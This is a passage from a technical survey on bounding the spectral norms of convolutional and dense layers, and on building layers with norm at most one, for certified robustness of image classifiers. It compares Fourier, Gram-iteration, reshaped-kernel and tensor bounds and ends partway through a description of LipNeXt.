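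A spectrally normalised layer appears to have norm 1 by construction, so it is easy to forget that last calculation. PyTorch runs 15 power steps when it sets up a normalised layer and, by default, one more each time the program reads the weights in training mode. In the manual's example for *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm*, a normalised layer with 20 inputs and 40 outputs has norm 1.0081. In a network of 20 layers with this norm, the product of the norms would be 1.175, so a certified radius calculated by assuming each norm is 1 would be 17.5% too large.

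## Convolutional layers: which operator the bound applies to

The matrix that a convolutional layer applies to an image depends on the stored kernel, the padding, the image's size and the stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step). A bound that is exact for one of these matrices can be false for another that comes from the same kernel.

### The matrix behind a kernel

A kernel (a, b, c) in one dimension computes each output as a times the left neighbour plus b times the point itself plus c times the right neighbour. On four points, the two kinds of padding give these matrices, row by row:

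| Output | Zero padding | Circular padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, 0, 0 | b, c, 0, a |
| 2 | a, b, c, 0 | a, b, c, 0 |
| 3 | 0, a, b, c | 0, a, b, c |
| 4 | 0, 0, a, b | c, 0, a, b |

The first is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning each diagonal is constant. The second is also circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front.

For an n×n image, the matrix of a two-dimensional convolution consists of n×n blocks. Each block is Toeplitz or circulant, and the blocks are arranged in the same pattern. A layer with several channels has one such matrix for each pair of input and output channels, so its full matrix has c_out·n² rows and c_in·n² columns, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels.

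Most image classifiers use zero padding, but most of the theory assumes circular padding, because circulant matrices have a simple set of singular vectors.

### One small matrix per frequency

For each whole number j from 0 to n − 1, there is a wave whose value at position x is e^(2πijx/n). Shifting this wave around the circle only multiplies it by a constant. A circulant matrix is a weighted sum of such shifts, so it also multiplies the wave by a constant, which is the Fourier transform of the kernel at frequency j. The n waves are perpendicular to each other, so the matrix's singular values are the absolute values of these n constants.

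Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this to layers with many channels. Suppose every input channel contains the same two-dimensional wave, with frequencies u and v, but with its own amplitude. Every output channel then contains that wave too, and the output amplitudes are a small matrix P(u,v) times the input amplitudes. Row c and column d of this matrix hold the Fourier transform, at that frequency, of the kernel from input channel d to output channel c. The singular values of the whole layer are those of the n² small matrices taken together, so

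σ1(layer) = the largest σ1(P(u,v)) over all frequencies.

For a 56×56 image and 64 channels, this replaces one matrix with about 40 billion entries by 3,136 matrices of size 64×64. Together they have about 12.8 million complex entries, which take 103 megabytes in single precision. The arithmetic needed to compute the singular values falls by a factor of roughly n⁴, or about ten million.

The calculation takes two lines of NumPy, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the singular values. The kernel's two spatial dimensions must come first, whereas PyTorch stores them last. The kernel must also be no larger than the image, since NumPy's transform would otherwise crop it without a warning. The result is exact up to rounding for circular padding and stride 1.

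### Gram iteration on each block

Computing thousands of singular value decompositions is slow, so Delattre and colleagues use Gram iteration to bound the norm of every P(u,v) in parallel and return the largest bound. Each bound is at least the norm of its block, so the largest is at least the norm of the layer. Each block has its own rescaling factor, and the program must undo the rescaling before it compares the bounds.

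Splitting the matrix into blocks tightens the bound and reduces the computation. Each 64×64 block has rank at most 64, so after six products the bound is at most 64^(1/128), or about 1.033, times the norm. The full matrix can have rank up to 200,704, so the same six products could overestimate its norm by 10%.

For all the convolutional layers of ResNet18, the paper reports 0.039 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for the singular value decompositions. The first figure may be too low because of the likely timing error described earlier, but the two methods' values agree to within 0.01 on every layer.

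### The reshaped kernel

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes a second way to see a convolution, which matches how many programs compute it. Such a program copies out every patch of the image that the kernel covers and multiplies each patch by the same matrix. This matrix is the kernel reshaped to have c_out rows and h·w·c_in columns, where h and w are the kernel's height and width.

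Yoshida and Miyato used the norm of this small matrix in place of the layer's norm, and so did Miyato and colleagues in their 2018 paper on spectral normalisation. The matrix's norm takes little computation and does not depend on the image. But it measures how much the layer can stretch one patch, and the patches overlap.

A single-channel 3×3 kernel of ones shows the difference. Its reshaped matrix is a row of nine ones, with norm √9 = 3. Circular convolution with this kernel turns an image of all 1s into an image of all 9s, so the layer's norm is at least 9. The kernel's Fourier transform is largest at frequency zero, where it equals 9, so the norm is exactly 9. Dividing the kernel by 3 would reduce the reshaped matrix's norm to 1, but the layer's norm would still be 3. Twenty such layers would have a product bound of about 3.5 billion instead of 1.

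The overlap also gives the correction factor. Let T be the reshaped matrix. The squared length of the output is the sum of ‖T·patch‖² over all patches, which is at most σ1(T)² times the sum of the squared lengths of the patches. Each pixel belongs to at most hw patches, so that sum is at most hw times the squared length of the image. Therefore

σ1(T) ≤ σ1(layer) ≤ √(hw) · σ1(T).

The lower bound is the result by Tsuzuku and colleagues mentioned earlier. The upper bound holds for both kinds of padding, because zero padding only puts some pixels into fewer patches. For the kernel of ones, the upper bound is 3 × 3 = 9, which is exact.

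Singla and Feizi list the corrected norms for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Dividing these by the correction factor gives the uncorrected reshaped norms, which are too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 for the sixteen 3×3 layers listed and by a factor of 3.9 for the 7×7 input layer. The product of these seventeen factors is about two million.

### Four reshapings, and a bound that power iteration breaks

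The reshaped matrix T is one of four that Singla and Feizi use. The block P(u,v) is a sum over the positions in the kernel, in which each position contributes a c_out×c_in matrix multiplied by a vertical and a horizontal phase (a complex number of absolute value 1). These matrices can be arranged into a larger one in several ways, with the phases collected on the left, on the right or on both sides:

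- R has height h·c_out and width w·c_in.
- S has height w·c_out and width h·c_in.
- T has height c_out and width h·w·c_in.
- U has height h·w·c_out and width c_in.

In each case the h vertical phases form a vector of length √h, and the w horizontal phases form one of length √w. The norm of P(u,v) is therefore at most √(hw) times the norm of the arranged matrix, whatever the frequency. Since all four bounds are valid, so is the smallest:

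σ1(layer) ≤ √(hw) · min(σ1(R), σ1(S), σ1(T), σ1(U)).

The arrangement that gives the tightest bound depends on the weights. For the first layer of ResNet18, T gives 28.89 and the others give between 46 and 78, while the true circular norm is 15.92. For the last 3×3 layer, U gives the tightest bound. The bound gets looser as the kernel grows. For random kernels with 64 input and output channels, it was 1.38 times the norm at size 2×2 and 2.55 times at 7×7. For a 1×1 kernel, whose patches don't overlap, all four bounds are exact.

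The proof assumes that the four norms are exact, but programs usually compute them by power iteration, which underestimates them. With a 1×1 kernel, the exact bound equals the layer's spectral norm, so an underestimate of the bound is too low to be a valid upper bound. For the ResNet18 layer with 256 input channels, 512 output channels and a 1×1 kernel, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 from 50 steps of power iteration, against a reference value of 2.05. The circular Fourier calculation and Gram iteration both gave 2.05.

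An experiment in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gave a similar result for a random 3×3 kernel with 512 channels and a stride of 4. The patches don't overlap at that stride, so the four-way minimum should again equal the norm. After 150 steps, the computed minimum was 89.98, which is below the layer's norm of at least 90.12.

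Replacing power iteration with Gram iteration or a Cholesky check restores the guarantee. Any one of the four matrices is enough for a valid bound. For a 3×3 layer with 512 channels, the Gram matrices of T and U can be as small as 512×512, so either method takes little time on one of them after training.

### Why a circular bound can fail for zero padding

The kernel (1, −1) outputs each point minus its right neighbour. On three points, the circular matrix has rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). Its singular values are |1 − e^(2πij/3)| for j = 0, 1 and 2, which are 0, 1.732 and 1.732. With zero padding, the last row becomes (0, 0, 1), and the norm is 2cos(π/7), or 1.802. The exact circular norm, 1.732, is therefore 4% too low for the zero-padded layer. Over 20 such layers, the certified radius would be 2.2 times larger than the correct product bound allows.

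This kernel responds most strongly to values that alternate in sign. On a circle with three points, two neighbours must have the same sign, so the values can't alternate all the way round. With zero padding, the first and last points aren't neighbours, so all three values can follow the alternating pattern.

For other kernels, the circular norm is larger. The 3×3 kernel of ones has circular norm 9 on every grid of at least 3×3, while its zero-padded norm is 7.46 on a 5×5 image and 8.95 on a 32×32 image. Trained networks contain both cases. Delattre and colleagues write that the circular norm was always equal to or slightly above the zero-padded reference in their ResNet18 measurements. Their table shows this for nearly every layer, but for one 3×3 layer with 128 channels it lists 4.39 for circular padding and 4.41 for zero padding. The reference comes from power iteration, so the true zero-padded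 norm could be higher still.

Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, explains the gap with the spectral density matrix, which is the same sum as P(u,v) but defined for every pair of real frequencies between −π and π. Circular padding samples this function on a regular n×n frequency grid. The zero-padded norm is at most the maximum of the matrix's spectral norm over all frequencies, and it approaches that maximum as the image grows. For (1, −1) the maximum is 2, reached at frequency π, where the signs alternate, and a three-point grid does not include that frequency.

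Yi also proves that the difference between zero-padded and circular singular values, averaged over the whole layer, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An average over thousands of singular values barely constrains the largest one. The paper also gives a method for approximating individual singular values, with an error of at most a constant divided by n. That error can have either sign, so the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

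### A larger grid

The circular calculation also gives a valid bound for zero padding if the image is placed in one corner of a larger circular grid and the rest is filled with zeros. If the grid has at least n + k − 1 points in each direction, where k is the width of the kernel, nothing wraps around. The zero-padded layer's outputs then equal the circular layer's outputs on the enlarged image at the original positions. The zero-padded layer's matrix is therefore a submatrix of the larger circular one, and since deleting rows and columns cannot raise the spectral norm, the norm of the larger matrix is an upper bound for the zero-padded layer.

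For (1, −1) on three points, the larger grid has four points. The circular norm there is |1 − (−1)| = 2, a valid upper bound on 1.802. A five-point grid gives a tighter bound of 1.902. For a 3×3 kernel on a 56×56 image, a 58×58 grid is enough, and it increases the number of small matrices by only 7%.

By the same argument, the zero-padded norm never falls as the image grows, because the matrix for a small image is a submatrix of the matrix for a larger one. A bound for large images therefore also holds for smaller ones with the same kernel. The circular norm can rise or fall as the image grows, as in the values 1.732, 2 and 1.902 on three, four and five points. Image size may also explain why published values for the same weights differ. For the last 3×3 layer of ResNet18, Grishina and colleagues give 6.80, while Delattre and colleagues measured 7.43 with zero padding.

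### The 2024 theorems on zero padding and smaller grids

In 2024 Delattre and colleagues extended Gram iteration to zero padding without using Fourier transforms. Apart from effects at the borders, the Gram matrix of a convolution is also a convolution, and its kernel comes from correlating the original kernel with itself. The method therefore needs only the kernel. After the last product, it sums the absolute values of the weights for each channel, takes the largest sum and then takes one square root for each product.

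For (1, −1), one product gives the kernel (−1, 2, −1). The absolute values of its entries add up to 4, so the bound is √4 = 2.

The program's bound converges to the maximum over all frequencies, which is a valid bound for every image size but exact only in the limit of large images. The theorem states that the bound converges to the norm of the zero-padded layer, but that norm depends on the image size, which the program never uses. For (1, −1) on three points, the bound stays at 2. For the kernel of ones on a 32×32 image, the limit of 9 is only 0.6% too high.

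The paper's second version of the bound uses the Frobenius norm and multiplies the sum of squared weights by k², where k is the width of the original kernel. This version can fall below the true norm. For the 3×3 kernel of ones, one product gives a 5×5 kernel whose squared weights add up to 361, so the bound is (9 · 361)^(1/4), or 7.55, while the true norm on a 32×32 image is 8.95. Using the width of the grown kernel, here 5, gives (25 · 361)^(1/4), or 9.75, and this corrected bound always holds by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The published algorithm uses the version with absolute values, which is sound.

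Memory limits the number of products because each one almost doubles the kernel's width. After six products, a 3×3 kernel has grown to 129×129, which for 64 channels means 68 million weights. The paper's experiments used six iterations on random kernels with up to 32 channels and a 32×32 image, small enough for NumPy to compute the norm of the full matrix. The paper's method was the most accurate of those compared, and 100 steps of power iteration gave an estimate below the true norm.

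Two further theorems deal with the frequencies that a grid misses. They compute the Gram bound on an n0×n0 grid and multiply it by

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ),

where t is the index of the Gram iterate. One theorem uses a small grid to bound the circular norm for larger images, which saves time. The other uses the circular calculation at the image's own size to bound the zero-padded norm.

Both theorems set α to 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋/n0, where ⌊k/2⌋ is half the kernel width, rounded down. The inequality behind their proofs requires twice that value, and with the printed value the first theorem can fail. The 3×3 kernel with rows (4, −2, 4), (−2, 1, −2) and (4, −2, 4) is a counterexample. On a 3×3 grid, its transform is at most 9 in absolute value. For t = 1, the printed α is 2/3 and the bound is 9 · √3, or about 15.6, but the norm on a 4×4 circular image is 25.

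The theorems are correct once α is doubled, but they then need a finer grid or fewer products. For a 224×224 image and a 3×3 kernel, a 32×32 grid reduces the number of small matrices by a factor of 49. At t = 3, the correct factor is 1.09, while the printed formula gives 1.04. At t = 4, the correct α is 1, for which the formula gives no bound.

There is a simpler correction that does not limit the number of products. For fixed unit vectors x and y, the number x*P(u,v)y varies with the frequency no faster than the kernel's own transform does. Applying the same inequality to this number shows that, for a kernel of odd width, the maximum over all frequencies is at most

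1/(1 − 2⌊k/2⌋/n0)

times the largest norm on the grid. For a 3×3 kernel and a 32×32 grid, this factor is 1.067 for any number of Gram products. In the example with norm 25, it gives 9 · 3 = 27. The 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues refers to the same inequality but describes 2⌊k/2⌋/n0 itself as the factor to multiply by. Anyone who followed that literally would reduce the bound to a sixteenth of its value on this grid.

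For zero padding, neither factor is necessary if the program can use a grid of n + k − 1 points. For the same number of products, this larger grid never gives a worse bound than the theorem with its corrected α.

### Stride

With a stride of 2, a layer computes only every second output in each direction. Its matrix contains only some rows of the stride-1 matrix, so a bound that ignores the stride is still valid, but it can be very loose. For the four strided layers of ResNet18 with kernels larger than 1×1, Grishina and colleagues report norms of 8.20, 2.80, 3.95 and 5.53, compared with 15.91, 4.71, 7.39 and 9.99 for the same kernels at stride 1.

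They remove this looseness by rewriting the layer. Because a stride-2 layer treats even and odd rows, and even and odd columns, differently, they split the image into four interleaved images of half the width and height and treat these as separate channels. The layer becomes an ordinary stride-1 convolution with four times as many input channels and a smaller kernel. A 7×7 kernel with stride 2, padded with zeros, becomes a 4×4 kernel, and the correction factor √(hw) falls from 7 to 4.

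Grishina and colleagues credit *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* with extending the exact circular formula to arbitrary strides. Gram iteration also works on the rewritten kernel, because the blocks are still small matrices, with c_out rows and 4·c_in columns for a stride of 2.

### Bounds that use only the kernel

Methods based on Fourier transforms take longer as the image grows, which matters most during training, when every update requires the norm. The four-way minimum and two other bounds depend only on the kernel, so the time to compute them doesn't grow with the image.

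The older of the two bounds comes from *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2020). It applies to zero padding and requires no iteration. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) explains that the bound builds on a theorem by Gray, which bounds the singular values of a Toeplitz matrix through the Fourier transform of its defining sequence, and extends this theorem first to nested Toeplitz matrices and then to convolutions. According to Delattre and colleagues, the bound is precise only for layers with a single input or output channel.

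Grishina and colleagues propose a tighter bound based on the spectral norm of the kernel as a tensor, an array with four indices. The spectral norm of a matrix is a maximum over two unit vectors. For the kernel, they take the maximum over four, one each for the output channels, the input channels, the height and the width. Call this number τ. Their theorem, which covers both kinds of padding, is

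τ ≤ σ1(layer) ≤ √(hw) · τ.

The upper bound follows from the same phases as before. Dividing the vertical and horizontal phases by √h and √w gives unit vectors, which are among those the maximum is taken over. τ is never larger than the norm of any reshaped matrix, because reshaping merges indices, which allows more general vectors. The new bound is therefore never worse than the four-way minimum. On random kernels, it was 0.8% to 13% above the norm, while the four-way minimum was 1.6 to 2.6 times the norm.

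The table compares the bounds on five layers of the pretrained ResNet18. The reshaped kernel has no correction factor here.

| Channels (out × in) and kernel | Reshaped kernel | Exact circular norm | Grishina and colleagues | Singla and Feizi | Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64, 3×3 | 3.11 | 6.00 | 8.56 | 9.32 | 17.59 |
| 128 × 128, 3×3 | 2.28 | 4.39 | 5.46 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
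| 512 × 512, 3×3 | 7.30 | 17.60 | 17.95 | 18.37 | 59.04 |
| 512 × 512, 3×3 | 2.75 | 7.48 | 7.52 | 7.60 | 57.33 |
| 512 × 256, 1×1 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 11.87 |

The formula by Araujo and colleagues gives a tighter bound than the four-way minimum when there are few channels. On the network's first layer, which has three input channels, it gives 22.25, compared with 28.89 for the four-way minimum.

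The four vectors in the definition of τ must be complex, even though the kernel is real. Grishina and colleagues construct a 2×2 kernel with two input and two output channels for which the maximum is 2 over real vectors and 4 over complex vectors. The correction factor is 2, so a program that used real vectors would report a bound of 4, although the layer has norm 8 on a 4×4 circular image.

A larger obstacle for certification is that programs compute τ with a version of power iteration that updates the four vectors in turn. Like ordinary power iteration, it approaches its target from below. It can also settle on a local maximum that is not the global one, so the authors recommend several random restarts. Therefore, although √(hw)·τ is an upper bound, √(hw) times the computed value is only an estimate. The four-way minimum is looser but easier to guarantee for a certificate, since Gram iteration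 works on its four matrices.

This matters less during training. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, computing the tensor bound with one update of the vectors per step raised the time per epoch from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. In the same test, Gram iteration on the Fourier blocks ran out of memory.

### Whole networks

Delattre and colleagues also combined the layer bounds into a bound for each of several networks trained on ImageNet. VGG networks are plain chains of layers, while ResNets also have connections that skip layers. They divided each network's bound by the corresponding value from 100 steps of power iteration on the zero-padded convolutions.

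| Network | Gram iteration | Exact circular norm | Singla and Feizi | Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| VGG19 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 30.6 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet34 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 4,982 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| ResNet50 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 3,338 | 6.7 × 10³¹ |
| ResNet101 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 4,026 | 6.6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ |

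Small per-layer differences compound quickly. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, so a ratio of 1.14 corresponds to a difference of about 1% per layer, and a ratio of 23.9 to about 28% per layer. A certificate based on the four-way minimum would have a radius 21 times smaller than one based on Gram iteration.

The reference is itself a lower estimate, so a ratio of 1.14 does not mean that Gram iteration overestimates by 14%. Part of the excess comes from power iteration that had not converged, and part from the difference between circular and zero padding. For ResNet34, the ratio is 1.82 for Gram iteration and 2.15 for the exact circular norm, even though Gram iteration cannot return less than that norm, which shows how much the reference varies. Both methods are deterministic, and the authors attribute the spread in their ratios, ±0.35 for this network, to the random starting vectors of the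 reference.

For the same reason, a ratio above 1 does not prove that a bound holds for the zero-padded network. Proving that would require repeating the calculation on grids of n + k − 1 points, or with the zero-padded version of Gram iteration.

Such a bound must also include the batch normalisation that follows most of these convolutions. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and Delattre and colleagues remark that bounds on whole networks rarely account for this. If one of these numbers is greater than 1, leaving them out can make the bound too low. Multiplying each output channel of the kernel by its number and then bounding the combined layer gives a bound at least as tight as bounding the two steps separately.

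## Layers built to have spectral norm at most one

Many certified networks restrict every layer to a spectral norm of at most 1, so the product bound is 1 and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design in the literature.

A certifier for such a network assumes L = 1 instead of computing L, so the guarantee depends on how exactly the layers satisfy the constraint.

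Rescaling the layers only after training achieves little, because dividing the weights by their norms shrinks both the Lipschitz constant L and the margin. Prach and Lampert (2022, *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*) therefore recommend imposing the constraint during training, so that the optimiser can look for weights that satisfy it and still fit the data.

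### Spectral normalisation

The most direct way to impose the constraint is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed this to stabilise the training of image generators, where no certificate depends on the exact norm. Their program stores one vector per layer and runs one step of power iteration from it at each update.

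If s is the estimate of σ1, the normalised matrix W/s has spectral norm σ1/s. Power iteration never overestimates σ1, so this norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the estimate is exact. After 10 steps on the example matrix, the norm of W/s is 1.0101.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) also reuses the vector and runs one step per update, but divides the weights only if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. A layer therefore stays unchanged if its estimate is below the limit, even when its actual norm is above it.

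Convolutions add a second error, because Miyato and colleagues normalise the reshaped kernel, whose norm can be well below the layer's. They note in a footnote that padding and stride affect the norm, but describe the difference as a predefined constant. However, the ratio between the two norms depends on the weights, and the constant √(hw) only bounds it.

Prach and Lampert write in their comparison of methods that spectral normalisation gives a formal guarantee only if the power iteration runs to convergence. A developer who wants to use L = 1 can instead divide the final weights by a guaranteed upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, such as the one from Gram iteration.

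### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the spectral norm to set the step size of a layer that subtracts a correction from its input:

z = x − h · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with h = 2/σ1(W)².

For any two inputs x and x′, ReLU multiplies the difference in each coordinate by some number between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the outputs differ by

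(I − hWᵀDW)(x − x′).

The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and σ1², so those of the matrix in brackets lie between 1 − hσ1² and 1. With h = 2/σ1², the lower limit is −1, so the layer can't increase the distance between any two inputs. A larger h would move the lower limit below −1.

This makes the layer sensitive to underestimates. With an estimate s of σ1, the layer's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 2(σ1/s)² − 1. An estimate that is 1% too low allows a constant of 1.041, and the excess over 1 is about four times what the same error causes in spectral normalisation. Over 20 layers, the product of these constants could reach 2.2.

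Meunier and colleagues run one step of power iteration per training update and 100 steps per layer for evaluation, which they consider enough for convergence. Their largest network has 120 convolutional and 15 dense layers. If every estimate were 0.1% too low, the product over all layers could reach 1.7. The actual errors may well be smaller, because about 200,000 training updates have refined the stored vector. But the procedure has no step that would detect a low estimate.

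They decided against using an upper bound because the bounds then available were loose enough to make the layers contract too much. They also describe computing the spectral norm as NP-hard, which is true of some other matrix norms but not of this one. Delattre later helped to develop Gram iteration, which largely fixes the looseness. Setting h to 2 divided by the square of a Gram bound guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

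### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's method needs no estimate of the norm. It starts from an unrestricted parameter matrix θ and divides each column i by √rᵢ to get the layer's weight matrix W, where rᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Columns of zeros stay zero.

The guarantee follows from diagonal dominance. Let R be the diagonal matrix with entries rᵢ. Each diagonal entry of R − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so for every vector v

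vᵀ(R − θᵀθ)v = Σ |mᵢⱼ| (vᵢ ∓ vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j, with a minus sign if mᵢⱼ is positive and a plus sign if it is negative. The right-hand side is never negative, so ‖θv‖² is at most Σ rᵢvᵢ². Dividing each entry of an input x by √rᵢ to get v turns this into ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖². So W has norm at most 1, whatever θ is.

For convolutions, the method correlates the kernel with itself and sums the absolute values of the result for each input channel. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the image size, and the guarantee holds for both zero and circular padding.

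If the columns of θ are perpendicular, θᵀθ is diagonal and all the singular values of W are 1. Otherwise the norm of W can be well below 1, because the row sums use absolute values, so positive and negative entries don't cancel. For example, three unit columns in the plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so every row sum is 2 and W has norm 0.866. When θ is a 1,024×1,024 matrix of independent normal entries, the norm of W is about 0.39.

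A deep network that started with such layers would shrink the signal too much, so Prach and Lampert initialise θ with perpendicular columns. Training tends to keep the columns nearly perpendicular, because this allows larger outputs and a lower loss. In a trained layer they examined, most dot products between different columns were very close to zero.

Delattre and colleagues tighten the rescaling with Gram iteration, taking row sums of a higher power of θᵀθ and then the corresponding root. The norm is still guaranteed to be at most 1 because taking square roots preserves the matrix ordering that the proof uses. For the three columns above, one more Gram product raises the rescaled layer's norm from 0.866 to 0.931. As the number of products grows, the norm approaches 1 from below and the method approaches exact spectral normalisation.

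They tested the tighter rescaling on SLL, a version of the convex potential layer that uses the row sums in place of the squared spectral norm. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 71.06% to 72.44% and VRA at radius 36/255 from 62.78% to 63.49%.

### Björck orthogonalisation

A layer whose spectral norm is 1 may still shrink vectors in most directions, which weakens the signal and the gradients in a deep network. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Networks with orthogonal layers often replace ReLU with MaxMin, which also preserves length because it only sorts the numbers in each pair.

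Björck orthogonalisation, named after one of the authors of a 1971 algorithm, repeatedly replaces W by

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) = ½(3W − WWᵀW).

This is the classical Newton–Schulz iteration. It keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value σ to (3σ − σ³)/2. Brau and colleagues recommend first rescaling W to norm at most 1, which ensures that the nonzero singular values converge to 1.

If a matrix has spectral norm at most 2, one step brings the norm to at most 1 in exact arithmetic. The step replaces each singular value σ with the absolute value of (3σ − σ³)/2, since a negative value only reverses the output direction. As σ rises from 0, the expression rises to its maximum of 1 at σ = 1, then falls to 0 at √3 and −1 at σ = 2.

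| Singular value before | (3σ − σ³)/2 | Singular value after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1495 | 0.1495 |
| 0.9 | 0.9855 | 0.9855 |
| 1.0101 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 1.35 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | −1.48 | 1.48 |

A single step is thus enough to repair a rough spectral normalisation, provided the power-iteration estimate is at least half the true norm. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 20 power steps from a fresh random vector, the formula given earlier gives a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ that the estimate is lower than this. A developer who needs certainty can use Gram iteration to check that the norm is below 2. Three matrix products are enough to confirm this for any matrix with rank up to 1,000 and norm up to 1.29.

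Making the matrix nearly orthogonal takes longer. Small singular values grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per step, so one that starts at 0.01 needs about a dozen steps to get close to 1. Stopping earlier leaves a layer that shrinks some directions, but its norm is still at most 1.

Some methods add a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I to the training loss. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty is a Björck step if the step size gives the coefficient ½. With a coefficient of 0.1, a step would reduce a singular value of 1.01 only to 1.008. Such penalties bring the norm close to 1 but do not guarantee that it is at most 1.

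For a convolution, a program can compute ½(3Wx − WWᵀWx) by applying the layer, its transpose and the layer again. This works for either kind of padding as long as the program uses the exact transpose, but it roughly triples the computation.

### Matrix exponentials and the Cayley transform

Other methods build an orthogonal matrix from a skew-symmetric one, meaning a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. For any square θ, the matrix θ − θᵀ has this property. The eigenvalues of A are imaginary numbers iλ, so those of its exponential

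exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

are e^(iλ). These have absolute value 1, and exp(A) is orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, use this series but cut it off after a fixed number of terms.

By Taylor's theorem, stopping just before the term Aᵏ/k! changes the result by at most σ1(A)ᵏ/k!, so the norm is at most

1 + σ1(A)ᵏ/k!.

With k = 6 terms, the excess is at most 0.0014 if σ1(A) = 1, but the bound rises to about 1 if σ1(A) = 3. Using 12 terms lowers the latter bound to 0.0011. The guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on σ1(A).

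*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SOC controls σ1(A) with Singla and Feizi's four-way bound. If a program computes that bound by power iteration, both the bound and the error bound for the series may be too low. The paper also cites earlier work that found SOC layers whose Lipschitz constants exceeded 1 because the series was truncated.

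Whether the truncated series can increase the norm depends on where it is cut off and on |λ|. Cutting it off after A² multiplies the length of an eigenvector by √(1 + λ⁴/4), which is more than 1 for every nonzero λ. Cutting it off after A³ makes this factor √(1 − λ⁴/12 + λ⁶/36), which is at most 1 when |λ| ≤ √3. After A⁴, the factor is at most 1 when |λ| ≤ √8.

The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, avoids truncation. Its eigenvalues, (1 − iλ)/(1 + iλ), all have absolute value 1. The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of I + A are 1 + iλ, which is never zero. In exact arithmetic the result is orthogonal for every θ, but computing it requires solving a linear system for each layer or, with convolutions, for each frequency.

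LOT constructs an orthogonal layer with a closed formula, which multiplies a parameter matrix by the inverse square root of its Gram matrix, but it approximates that inverse square root iteratively with Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that the approximation could break orthogonality when the parameters were ill-conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Initializing the weights with a common random scheme instead of the identity was enough to produce a layer that wasn't orthogonal.

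### BRONet

BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues propose, uses the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows and its columns are linearly independent. Let P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the projection onto the span of those columns. Since P² = P, squaring I − 2P gives I − 4P + 4P = I. W is also symmetric, so WᵀW = I and W is orthogonal. Geometrically, W reverses every vector in the span of V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged.

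For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula to the small matrix at each frequency. It pads the image with zeros, performs a circular convolution on the enlarged image, and crops the output. Padding and cropping both keep the norm at most 1. The network runs this same operation when it classifies an image, so the proof covers the padding the network actually uses.

The orthogonality proof doesn't cover the whole network. Lai and colleagues leave the initial convolution unconstrained and only regularise its norm, because they found this improves training. On ImageNet they do the same for six more convolutions. They say such regularisation relies on power-iteration estimates. If the certificate uses those estimates too, it has the same weakness as spectral normalisation. A sound certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound for each of these layers, and L is then the product of those bounds rather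 than 1.

The Fourier transforms also require complex numbers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare the resulting memory and computation to those of 64-bit arithmetic and note that BRONet can't take full advantage of hardware built for low precision.

### LipNeXt

Instead of using ordinary convolutions, each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R and moves some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. It then multiplies by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M. The shifts wrap around at the borders, so they only rearrange numbers and preserve length exactly. The activation takes absolute values of some channels, which cannot increase distances.

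The optimiser keeps R and M close to orthogonal by multiplying them at each update by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A. To save time, Hu and colleagues cut off the series according to the Frobenius norm of A:

- after A² if it is below 0.05
- after A³ from 0.05 to 0.25
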